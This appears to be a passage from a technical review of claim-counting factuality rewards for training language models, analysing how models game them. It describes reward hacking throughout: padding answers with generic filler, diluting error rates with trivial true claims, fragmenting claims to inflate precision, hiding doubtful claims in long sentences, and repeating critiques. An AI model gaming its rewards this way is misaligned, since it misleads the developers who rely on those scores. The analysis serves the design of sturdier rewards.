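Adding a claim therefore raises the score, on average, if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the current score. A general fact about the subject's profession almost always passes. Suppose a biography of a lawyer again has ten true and ten false claims. Adding ten true statements about lawyers in general raises this part of the reward from 10/21 = 0.48 to 20/31 = 0.65. Even if the biography loses the relevance bonus of 0.1 as a result, its total reward rises by 0.07. Filters such as *CORE* address the same weakness in ordinary precision.

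In their own training run, Amatya and colleagues found answers that follow this pattern. The last column of the table gives the first part of the reward.

| Subject of the requested biography | What the answer mostly covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origin of the names Alexandre and Hohagen | 0.75 |
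| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the same period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

The same model's biographies had an average precision of 0.36, so a typical one would have scored about half as much as the answer on garden designers, even with the relevance bonus. The answers come from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but the term adds at most 0.1, so including it would hardly have changed their rank. A repeat run with the term included gave almost the same results.

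In both runs, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims. This shows that filler was rewarded, but not that the model learned to write more of it. Of the trained model's biographies, 36% contained at least one filler claim, which is at the low end of the range for the models that answer at length. The average amount of filler per answer is the average number of supported claims minus the average number of supported claims that passed the relevance filter. On biographies, it fell from 1.4 claims before training to 1.1 after. On general instructions, it rose from 4.0 to 4.4. These changes are small, and the filter wrongly discards many relevant claims, so the run gives little evidence that training increased filler.

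### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. The table compares it with three of the other methods they tested and omits FAITH, the one with very short answers.

| Method | What the training favours | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | General instructions: supported claims | General instructions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
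| Untrained model | – | 12.0 | 0.351 | 19.9 | 0.618 |
| FLAME | Higher precision on factual questions | 10.6 | 0.338 | 18.2 | 0.621 |
| FactAlign | F1@100 above the model's own average | 11.7 | 0.343 | 18.1 | 0.598 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals over errors | 11.3 | 0.281 | 20.8 | 0.582 |
| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance | 10.1 | 0.342 | 17.6 | 0.624 |

None of these methods had significantly higher precision than the untrained model, and KnowRL had significantly lower precision on biographies. FactGRPO's relevance-filtered F1@20 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This was the only significant gain among these methods, and it depended on the choice of $K$.

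This is weaker evidence against FactGRPO than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained for about 3,700 steps and updated all of the model's weights. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% as many, and updated only a small set of added weights. Their average reward in five successive blocks of 80 steps was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. The reward barely changed, so the model learned little about either answering better or exploiting the reward.

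Before the evaluation, Amatya and colleagues predicted that the gain would be far below the published one. In the original setup, their precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9%, compared with 25.9 to 47.1% in the original paper. On general instructions, it rose from 61.9 to 64.7%, compared with 60.2 to 79.7%. The number of supported claims fell on both, whereas the original paper reports a rise. Amatya and colleagues conclude that their run, which used a tenth of the budget, doesn't test the method itself. It does show that the gains don't appear quickly, and nobody seems to have repeated the full training independently.

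FactGRPO's accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.6% to 23.1%. The claim-based reward probably didn't cause this drop, because accuracy was already 23.6% after the first stage of training, in which the model only imitates selected answers.

Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign's published model instead of repeating the training. It made almost as many claims per answer as its base model (45.2 versus 46.0), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. A training signal that uses claim counts can therefore reduce errors without inflating the count, although this test didn't check whether the claims were relevant.

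Amatya and colleagues also retrained FLAME on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its FActScore on biographies was 54.2, compared with 51.6 for a model they trained without attention to factuality. But a judge preferred FLAME's answers to that model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models, and the replacements may account for some of the difference. The pattern still resembles the preference experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training on precision alone raised precision but made the answers less helpful.

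### Baichuan-M3 and the dilution of errors

A reward can also use claim counts as a penalty for errors. The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters whose predecessor had learned from checklists of what a good medical answer should contain. Once the predecessor met the common criteria, it chased further points by adding rarer clinical details, which made errors more likely. The simplest remedy subtracts the error rate from the checklist score:

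$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The Baichuan-M3 Team names two ways to exploit this formula. In *redundancy-induced dilution*, the model adds many correct statements of little value. If 5 of 40 claims are wrong, the error rate is 0.125. Adding 40 true claims halves that rate without correcting any errors. In *penalty-induced conservatism*, the model writes shorter, more cautious answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

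To prevent dilution, the team groups similar claims. An 8-billion-parameter model extracts the claims, and a search program labels each one as supported, refuted or uncertain. The system then uses embeddings to cluster similar claims and keeps one representative, $c_k$, from each cluster. The penalty is then

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, e_k}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}, \qquad w_k = \max_j \cos(c_k, s_j)$$

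where $e_k$ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence $s_j$ in the answer. The table shows the effect of clustering on the invented answer above, with all weights equal.

| Answer | Plain error rate | Clustered error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 different claims, 5 of them wrong | 0.125 | 0.125 |
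| The same, plus 20 paraphrases of one correct claim | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| The same 40 claims, plus 20 different trivial claims | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Clustering stops dilution by paraphrase, but not by distinct true statements. The team intends the weights to address this by making errors in central statements count more than errors in marginal ones. But the formula weights each claim by how closely it matches the most similar sentence in the same answer. A trivial claim that forms its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly, so its weight is close to 1. A diagnosis from a long sentence that also covers a dose and two exceptions may match less closely and get a lower weight. The formula may therefore give the highest weights to the kind of padding it should discount.

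The embeddings can also fail to distinguish claims that differ only in a number. The Baichuan-M3 Team acknowledges this problem in another part of its system, which saves time by reusing earlier verdicts for similar claims and may treat two different doses as equivalent. The team relies on the clustered penalty to reduce the harm, but clustering also uses similarity, so it could merge a wrong dose with a correct one and drop the error from the count.

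### A penalty that depends on quality

To prevent overly cautious answers, the team applies the penalty only to answers that already do well on the checklist:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad g(R_{\text{task}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)/0.20}}$$

The factor $g$ is close to 0 when the checklist score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. A model that writes poor answers can therefore improve them without losing points for errors. If it deleted content to avoid errors, it would lower its checklist score and gain almost nothing.

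The formula has a side effect that the report doesn't discuss. The table gives the total reward for answers with two error shares.

| Checklist score | Factor $g$ | Total reward with 4% errors | Total reward with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.863 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.751 |

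With a 4% error rate, a higher checklist score always brings a higher reward, but at 20%, an answer that scores 0.80 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.95 because the penalty grows faster than the score. This can happen whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims are wrong or uncertain, because the penalty factor rises 12.5 times as fast as the score near 0.85. The average rate in the team's experiments was mostly below 8%, so the problem would mainly affect answers with unusually high error rates.

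### What the Baichuan experiments found

The finished model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 66.2 for a version trained without the factuality penalty. The penalty reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%.

An experiment in the appendix compares three rewards that start from the same partly trained model:

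- With only the checklist reward, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, the highest of the three, but the error rate rose to 0.08.
- With the simple penalty added, the error rate fell, but the HealthBench score dropped sharply, which the team attributes to overly cautious answers.
- With the clustered and weighted penalty and the factor $g$, the error rate fell to about 0.035 and the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.665.

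The last run changed the clustering, the weights and the factor together, so it can't show which of them helped. The factor addresses excessive caution, which was the problem seen with the simple penalty, so it may account for most of the improvement, with clustering adding little. The report names dilution as a danger but gives no figures for how often it happened.

The evaluation doesn't rule out dilution either, because it divides errors by total claims. A model that added true but useless statements would lower its measured error rate in the evaluation as well as in training. The HealthBench score offers some protection against this, since it covers more than accuracy. The report doesn't give claim counts for each version, which would have settled whether dilution occurred.

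The extractor adds noise to the reward. It found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted from the same texts, and 45.6% of its own claims were missing from GPT-5's list, though some of these may be valid claims that GPT-5 missed. Before training for this task, the same kind of model found only 30.5% of GPT-5's claims.

### Rewarding as many claims as before

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, started from a stricter reward and had more trouble with short answers. Their reward for long answers is

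$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{information density}}$$

The first term is 1 if every claim in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. The format penalty applies to faults such as garbled text or meaningless repetition. An LLM judge sets the *information density penalty* to 1 for an answer that covers the question and nothing more, 0.5 for one with some additional information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. Despite its name, this penalty doesn't involve a count per unit of length, so it encourages detail regardless of how many words the detail takes.

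Under the all-or-nothing term, every additional claim risks losing the reward. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with 20 claims then has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one with 5 claims has a 77% chance. If the long answer avoids the density penalty and the short one incurs the full penalty, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.57, so the short answer still has the higher expected reward.

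The trained models made fewer claims. The number of supported claims in the table is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Share correct | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
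| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but in five of the six, the responses contained fewer correct facts. The exception is Qwen3-4B on the FActScore biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong. The trained Qwen3-4B models also refused about 30% of the questions on that benchmark, which is sensible when the model has no information about the person.

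Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers detailed. One gave the model a reward of 1 if a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The other used the number of claims, where $N$ is the count for the new answer and $N_0$ the count for the original model's answer to the same question:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{N}{N_0}\right)$$

Rewarding the ratio raised the number of claims late in training, and the answers became more verbose. But this version had the lowest accuracy of the three on Facts Grounding, LongFact and FActScore. Using a judge's comparison as the reward kept accuracy more stable but didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate ones, despite instructions to ignore accuracy.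 They present these results as training curves without exact figures, so the size of the accuracy loss is unclear.

The ratio counts every claim, supported or not, so an invented claim moves a short answer as close to the target as a true one does. The all-or-nothing term penalizes only the first error, because it then falls to 0 and further invented claims can't lower it. If an answer probably contains an error anyway, the model can only gain by adding more claims. Chen and colleagues counted only supported claims in their detail term, and their models stayed far more precise than the untrained one, although the answers drifted off topic.

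GPT-OSS-120B both extracted and checked the claims during training. Results were worse in early experiments that used a version of Gemini Flash, so the balance between accuracy and detail may also depend on how strict the checker is.

### Whether anyone has rewarded density itself

None of these experiments rewarded claim density, the number of supported claims per unit of length, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Chen and colleagues reward precision and the number of supported claims, the Baichuan-M3 reward penalizes the share of wrong claims, and Wang and colleagues' ratio compares one claim count with another. A model could use twice as many words to make the same claims without changing any of these reward terms.

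Some rewards resemble claim density in name or form. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines coverage of a checklist of facts with a model's estimate of how truthful the claims are. Off-topic facts earn no credit for coverage because they aren't on the checklist, but the combined reward doesn't measure density. The materiality reward for Thomson averages a judge's labels over sentences, so it divides by length but doesn't count claims.

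*InfoDensity* (2026) scores a model's chain of reasoning by multiplying a quality score by a term that favours shorter text. The quality score depends on how far and how quickly the model's uncertainty falls from step to step. Success on reasoning traces wouldn't show that the same approach works for reports, because a trace only has to lead to the right answer, while a report has to inform a reader.

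*LongR* (2026) trains models to use long documents and rewards each segment of text by how much a document reduces the model's uncertainty about it. In one version, *absolute density*, the reward was the size of the reduction. The model learned to write verbose or obscure segments, because text that starts out very uncertain leaves more room for a reduction. For example, if the document lowers the uncertainty of one segment from 10 to 2 and of another from 100 to 70, the reductions are 8 and 30, so the second segment gets the larger reward. As shares of the starting values, the reductions are 80% and 30%, so the first segment would get the larger reward. A relative measure of this kind performed best in the tests.

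The closest evidence on claim density comes from gemma-2b, a small model that Amatya and colleagues retrained with FactAlign's method, which favours answers with a high F1@100. Density wasn't the target, but it rose from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words. Over 570 answers per model, the average length fell from 705 to 593 words. These averages imply that claims per answer grew only from about 54 to 59, so most of the rise in density came from shorter text.

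Part of the 30% rise in claims per 100 words was a real improvement, since the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. But unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. A reward that counted all claims per 100 words would therefore have risen by 30% even though the model had become less accurate.

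## Claim fragmentation and rewards that resist it

Claims per 100 words can rise because a text contains more information, or because one piece of information counts as several claims. Either the extractor or the writer can cause this fragmentation.

An extractor causes fragmentation when it splits the same text more finely. One method extracted five claims from the sentence about Hitchcock's death, and another extracted fifteen. Scores from different extractors are therefore hard to compare, but this matters less when one extractor scores every text. A writer can also cause fragmentation by changing the text, for example by splitting one sentence with three details into three short sentences. An extractor that takes at least one claim from every sentence may then count more claims.

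During training, a model can learn which sentences a fixed extractor splits most finely. In Wanner and colleagues' list of fifteen claims, four come from the phrase "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers", one for each pair of verb and object. By the same rule, adding two words to make "captivate, inspire and delight audiences, critics and filmmakers" raises the count to nine.

### What splitting does to precision

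Suppose an answer has six true claims and four false ones, so its precision is 0.60. The model then splits three of the true claims into three pieces each. The answer now has 3 + 9 = 12 true claims and the same four false ones, so its precision rises to 12/16 = 0.75 even though it gives the reader no new information.

If $S$ of $T$ claims are true, splitting one true claim into $m$ pieces changes precision from $S/T$ to

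$$\frac{S+m-1}{T+m-1}$$

which is higher whenever the answer contains at least one false claim. The gain comes from splitting selectively. If the model split all ten claims into three, and every piece of a false claim were false, precision would stay at 18/30 = 0.60.

A false claim often has only one wrong detail, though. If each of the four false claims splits into two true pieces and one false piece, and the six true claims stay whole, precision rises to 14/18 = 0.78. The model can also raise precision by merging the four false claims into one long sentence that the extractor leaves whole. If the true claims are split as before, precision is then 12/13 = 0.92. A model that learned this exploit would write its high-confidence claims in short sentences and its low-confidence claims in long ones.

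Splitting the three true claims also raises F1@K from 0.55 to 0.86 when the target is 12 supported claims. It raises $S/(T+1)$, the precision term that Chen and colleagues used as a reward, from 0.55 to 0.71. That gain is larger than their relevance bonus of 0.1, which the model would probably still get because the pieces stay on topic.

### When splitting raises density

Splitting usually adds words, so it raises density only if the number of claims grows by a larger factor than the number of words. Consider this sentence:

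- The 2021 trial in Denmark enrolled 412 adults.

A model could rewrite its eight words as fourteen:

- The trial ran in 2021. It took place in Denmark. It enrolled 412 adults.

Suppose the 1,000-word example report contains ten sentences like the original, and the model rewrites them all, which adds 60 words. A coarse extractor counts each original sentence as one claim, while a fine extractor already finds three. Neither extractor would split the report's other 30 claims.

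| Extractor | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 40 claims in 1,000 words, or 4.0 per 100 | 60 claims in 1,060 words, or 5.7 per 100 |
| Fine | 60 claims in 1,000 words, or 6.0 per 100 | 60 claims in 1,060 words, or 5.7 per 100 |

Splitting raises the density under the coarse extractor, because the number of claims grows by 50% and the number of words by 6%. With the fine extractor, the number of claims stays the same, so the extra words lower the density.

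The coarse extractor is very vulnerable to this exploit. At 4.0 claims per 100 words, an additional claim raises density if it adds fewer than 25 words, and the pieces in this example add three words each. Most of a report's words are in sentences with few claims, so a few choppy passages can raise the average considerably.

A fine-grained extractor is a partial defence against fragmentation, because the writer gains little by using short sentences. But it also increases the reward for sentences that combine several verbs with several objects, because it counts each combination as a claim.

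### Why deduplication doesn't catch fragments

Deduplication doesn't fix claim fragmentation, because it looks only for claims that repeat or entail each other. When a claim about a trial is split into the trial's year, location and number of patients, none of the three pieces entails another. An entailment model therefore correctly keeps them all, and each counts as much as the whole claim did. An embedding model could merge them only at a similarity threshold so low that it would also merge separate facts.

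CORE selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another, which can make fragmentation worse if all weights are equal. Jiang and colleagues show this with a sentence that describes a man as highly motivated, with excellent communication and interpersonal skills. The extractor lists four claims: his motivation, his communication skills, his interpersonal skills, and both skills together. The combined claim entails each of the separate skill claims, so CORE can keep either the combined claim or the two separate ones. With equal weights, it keeps the two separate claims because their total weight is higher.

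Surprise weights change the choice. With the weight of a claim equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, CORE prefers the whole claim $c_1$ to its pieces $c_2$ and $c_3$ if

$$P(c_1) < P(c_2) \cdot P(c_3)$$

where all probabilities are conditional on the list of obvious statements. The table shows three cases with invented probabilities.

| Relation between the pieces | Probability of each piece | Probability of both | Weight of the whole claim | Sum of the pieces' weights |
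|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Usually true together, such as "born in Brazil" and "speaks Portuguese" | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.0285 | 3.56 | 6.73 |
| Rarely true together | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.91 |

When a claim is split into two independent pieces, their weights add up to the weight of the whole claim. CORE subtracts a small amount from every weight, so the pieces lose twice as much and CORE keeps the whole claim. When the pieces usually occur together, CORE keeps both, and their combined weight is nearly twice that of the whole claim.

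When the pieces of a claim rarely occur together, CORE keeps the claim whole, which stops a model from raising its precision by listing alternatives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that says a coin lands both heads and tails. Checking the two outcomes separately would give a precision of 50%, while CORE keeps the contradictory claim whole and gives 0.

This protection requires the whole claim to be on the extractor's list. If the writer has split the claim into separate sentences, the extractor may list only the pieces, so CORE has no whole claim to choose. It keeps all the pieces and counts each one equally. To remove the gain from splitting, an evaluator would have to add up the weights of the selected claims instead of counting them. Three independent pieces would then add up to the weight of the original claim, but related pieces would still add up to more.

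### Scoring each piece given the earlier ones

The overcount disappears if the evaluator measures how surprising each piece is to someone who already knows the earlier ones. For pieces $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a list of obvious statements $H$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$-\log P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid H) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(a_i \mid H, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The left side is the weight of the whole claim, so the weights of the pieces always add up to it. In the example, "born in Brazil" has a weight of 3.51. If 95% of people born in Brazil speak Portuguese, "speaks Portuguese" adds 0.05, for a total of 3.56. In the opposite order, "speaks Portuguese" has a weight of 3.22 and "born in Brazil" adds 0.34, for the same total.

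This score needs no separate deduplication, because a repeated claim is certain given its first occurrence and so has a weight of 0. Precision can use the same weights by dividing the weight of the true claims by the total weight. If each of the ten claims in the earlier answer has a weight of 1, splitting three of the true ones leaves their combined weight at 3, and precision stays at 0.60.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. CORE tests a claim against one short statement at a time, but here the model would have to estimate the probability of the sixtieth claim in a report given the other fifty-nine. Small errors could also bring the exploit back. If the model overestimates the weight of every predictable piece by 0.1, twenty extra pieces add 2.0 to the total without adding any information.

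### Similarity weights and short sentences

The Baichuan-M3 reward weights each claim by its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which tends to favour claims stated alone in a short sentence. A model could therefore raise its reward just by changing where its sentences end.

Suppose the answer with six true and four false claims consists of long sentences, and every claim has a similarity of 0.70 to its sentence. The weighted error rate is 0.40. If the model moves each true claim into its own sentence, where its similarity is 1.00, and leaves the false ones where they are, the rate falls to 2.8/8.8 = 0.32 with the same number of claims. Splitting three of the true claims into three pieces each lowers it to 2.8/14.8 = 0.19. With equal weights, the same split would lower it only to 0.25.

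The similarities are invented, and the size of the effect would depend on the embedding model. The reward's clustering step would reduce the gain if it merged the pieces.

### Exploits that resemble fragmentation

Claim counts alone can't show whether a model has learned to fragment. After Amatya and colleagues retrained a gemma-2b model, its claims per 100 words rose by 30%, but cutting empty prose or stating more facts could cause the same rise. A direct test would be to have people mark the distinct facts in answers from before and after training, then divide the number of extracted claims by the number of facts. If this ratio rose, the model would be getting more claims out of each fact.

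*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of related exploits. It describes models trained to critique two answers and then choose the better one, with part of the reward based on how well their critiques matched those written by people. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote far too many critiques and its benchmark results got worse. When the reward used F1 instead, which also accounts for precision, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training. Its responses became very long, and the reward for matching critiques rose while the reward for choosing the right answer fell.

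Repeating a matching critique can raise the score in much the same way as splitting a true claim. Suppose the human made two critiques and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.40. If the model states the matching critique four times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57. In this system, an F1 above 0.5 earns the full reward for critique quality and a lower one earns nothing, so the copies would earn the model the full reward instead of none. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments first. That check could still miss fragments, because they differ from each other.

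Deduplication can create an exploit. In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the emotions that a person shows in a video. The metric treats synonyms as the same word so that the model doesn't lose points for choosing a different word from the human annotators. But extra synonyms don't lose points either, and each added word is another chance to match the annotators' list, so the model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words. Claim density would discourage this because the extra words still count towards the length.

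Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for lists longer than the annotators' list. If the annotators gave $y$ words and the model gave $o$, the three versions were:

| Penalty when $o > y$ | Multiplier for 8 words instead of 4 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| $\log y / \log o$ | 0.67 | 68.05 |
| $y / o$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $1/(o - y + 1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score by less than one point. The harshest one also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers preferred the other two.

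A text can also mislead the model that checks support. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) used word pairs common in highly rated summaries to build phrases without factual content, such as "the document discusses". Adding such a phrase to a summary raised the scores of four metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting an error. The phrase alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the summary. Scores from a prompted GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

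Ramprasad and Wallace also added random sentences from the source to summaries with errors. Most of the metrics then gave the summaries higher scores, often by as much as when an error was corrected. The researchers inserted all of this text themselves, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists, but not that a model would learn to exploit it in training.

### A checklist fixed before the answer

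A reward can avoid fragmentation by counting items on a checklist instead of claims in the answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* presents such a method, KLCF. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and keeps the supported ones. Removing duplicates and unimportant facts leaves a checklist of about ten or eleven facts per question.

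During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and labels every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. From these counts, the reward computes

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradicted}} + N_{\text{missing}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

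An answer that gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.86. Stating an item in three sentences instead of one doesn't change either figure, and repetition and off-topic facts don't raise them.

A model could add invented details that aren't on the checklist without losing any points. KLCF therefore includes a truthfulness reward, which averages a separate model's estimates of how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. Averaging makes the reward vulnerable to fragmentation again. If six claims have an estimate of 0.9 and four have 0.3, the average is 0.66. Splitting three of the likely claims into three pieces each raises it to 0.75, assuming every piece also gets 0.9. Truthfulness makes up half of the factual reward in the preferred version, so the factual reward would rise by 0.045.

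The results for Qwen2.5-14B show why the developers used both parts. Recall@32 is the recall term of F1@K with a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall@32 | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
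| Checklist | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

With the checklist alone, precision on LongWiki fell slightly. With truthfulness alone, the model became much more accurate but stated far fewer facts.

The developers also tried scoring only the claims that the checklist didn't cover. This would stop a model from raising the average by splitting checklist facts, but the model could still split other facts. Results were slightly worse on most measures, which they attribute partly to gaps in the checklist.

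Another experiment, which started from a different 14-billion-parameter model, compared KLCF with a reward that combined FActScore and the number of claims. Rewarding precision alone led to a LongFact win rate of 29.6%. Adding the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3%, and KLCF reached 79.3%. Recall@64 was 0.41, 0.65 and 0.67 respectively. The combined reward did almost as well as KLCF on recall, but that metric also counts extracted claims, so fragmentation could have raised it. The combined reward's high win rate suggests that the answers did improve, although it doesn't rule out some fragmentation.

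A fixed checklist also can't reward a correct and useful fact that was missing from all eight of the untrained model's answers. This suits KLCF's aim of drawing out knowledge already stored in a model, but it would be a serious limit for a research system meant to find new information.

### Length penalties in training

KLCF subtracts a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens. The penalty grows steadily until it reaches one point at 2,048 tokens. This prevents endless padding, but it does not penalize splitting sentences in an answer that stays below 850 tokens.

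A length penalty that starts with the first token would discourage every extra word, but subtracting it from the quality score can reward empty answers. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 points per 1,000 tokens. A good 1,000-token answer with a quality score of 0.80 ends up with 0, while a nearly empty 20-token answer with a score of 0.10 ends up with about 0.08. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in training. At every penalty strength they tested, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task performance fell.

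They propose multiplying the quality score $R$ by a length factor instead:

$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the model's answers to the same question, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$ and an average length of 500 tokens, the good answer scores 0.27 and the nearly empty one 0.10. An answer with a quality score of 0 gains nothing from being short. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this method raised the score from 41.0 to 44.0 compared with ordinary training and used 32% fewer tokens.

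Claim density also multiplies a count by a length factor, 1 divided by the number of words, but that factor grows without limit as the text gets shorter. The factor used by Li and colleagues never exceeds 1. Applied to a claim count $c$ and a length in words $w$ with average $\bar{w}$, their formula becomes

$$\frac{c}{1 + \alpha w/\bar{w}} = \frac{\bar{w}}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{c}{w + \bar{w}/\alpha}$$

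The fraction on the right is claim density with a constant added to the length, which is one of the corrections for the bias towards very short texts. Here the constant varies by question because it depends on the average length of the answers.

This stops a single dense sentence from outscoring a report, but it still rewards fragmentation. With $\alpha = 1$ and an average length of 500 words, the 1,000-word report with 40 claims scores 40/3 = 13.3. Its fragmented version, with 60 claims in 1,060 words, scores 60/3.12 = 19.2.

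Multiplication can also punish good answers when quality scores are close together. For example, if two answers score 0.80 and 0.75 and are 1,000 and 500 tokens long, their rewards with $\alpha = 0.3$ are 0.57 and 0.63, so training would make the better answer less likely. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an answer moved from one side of its group's average to the other. This happened to 11.73% of answers with graded quality scores, which claim-based rewards usually use, but only 0.30% when the scores were reduced to pass or fail.

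Their alternative first compares the answers on quality, then gives a bonus to above-average answers that are shorter than the other above-average ones. It leaves the rewards for all other answers unchanged. With output about 30% shorter than from training on quality alone, this method kept 98 to 102% of the quality improvement, compared with 68 to 76% for two earlier methods, including the one by Li and colleagues. The tests covered instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing, so they don't show how the method would work with a factuality reward.

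Weng and colleagues designed the bonus so that length cannot reverse a quality judgment. This removes the shortcut of writing very little, but it also prevents length from correcting a flawed quality score. If precision is the measure of quality and splitting claims raises it from 0.60 to 0.75, the fragmented answer is still judged better.

### A second extractor

Evaluating a model with a different extractor from the one used in training can reveal that the model has learned the training extractor's quirks. For example, a model that writes many combinations of verbs and objects would score well in training but gain less with an extractor that keeps joined phrases together. This check doesn't remove the incentive, because training still rewards the quirk, and it misses fragmentation that both extractors count.

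The extractors used for training and evaluation should differ in more than their prompts. KLCF extracts claims with a small model during training and uses the FActScore and VeriScore procedures for evaluation. But Qwen2.5-72B produced the small model's training examples, and it also extracts and checks claims in the evaluation. Any blind spots in Qwen2.5-72B could therefore affect both training and evaluation.

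A coarse and a fine extractor can be more informative together than either alone. In the Danish trial example, the coarse extractor counted 40 claims before the rewrite and the fine one counted 60, a coarse-to-fine ratio of 0.67. After the rewrite, both counted 60, so the ratio was 1.00. A rising ratio suggests that the writer is splitting claims in advance. It could also mean that the model has learned to write simpler sentences, so people would need to read some of the answers to tell which is happening.

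### Density as a threshold or an alarm

Developers can also limit the exploit by giving density a smaller role in training. They can require each answer to reach a minimum density, such as 3.0 claims per 100 words, and base the rest of the reward on other measures. Splitting claims to raise density from 3.0 to 6.0 then earns no extra reward.

The threshold still rewards splitting claims when a report falls just below the minimum. A 1,000-word report with 28 claims has a density of 2.8 per 100 words. Rewriting two sentences like the one about the Danish trial gives it 32 claims in 1,012 words, or 3.2 per 100, which is enough to pass. If the threshold were set well below the density of ordinary good answers, fewer of them would need splitting to pass, but answers with more padding would pass too.

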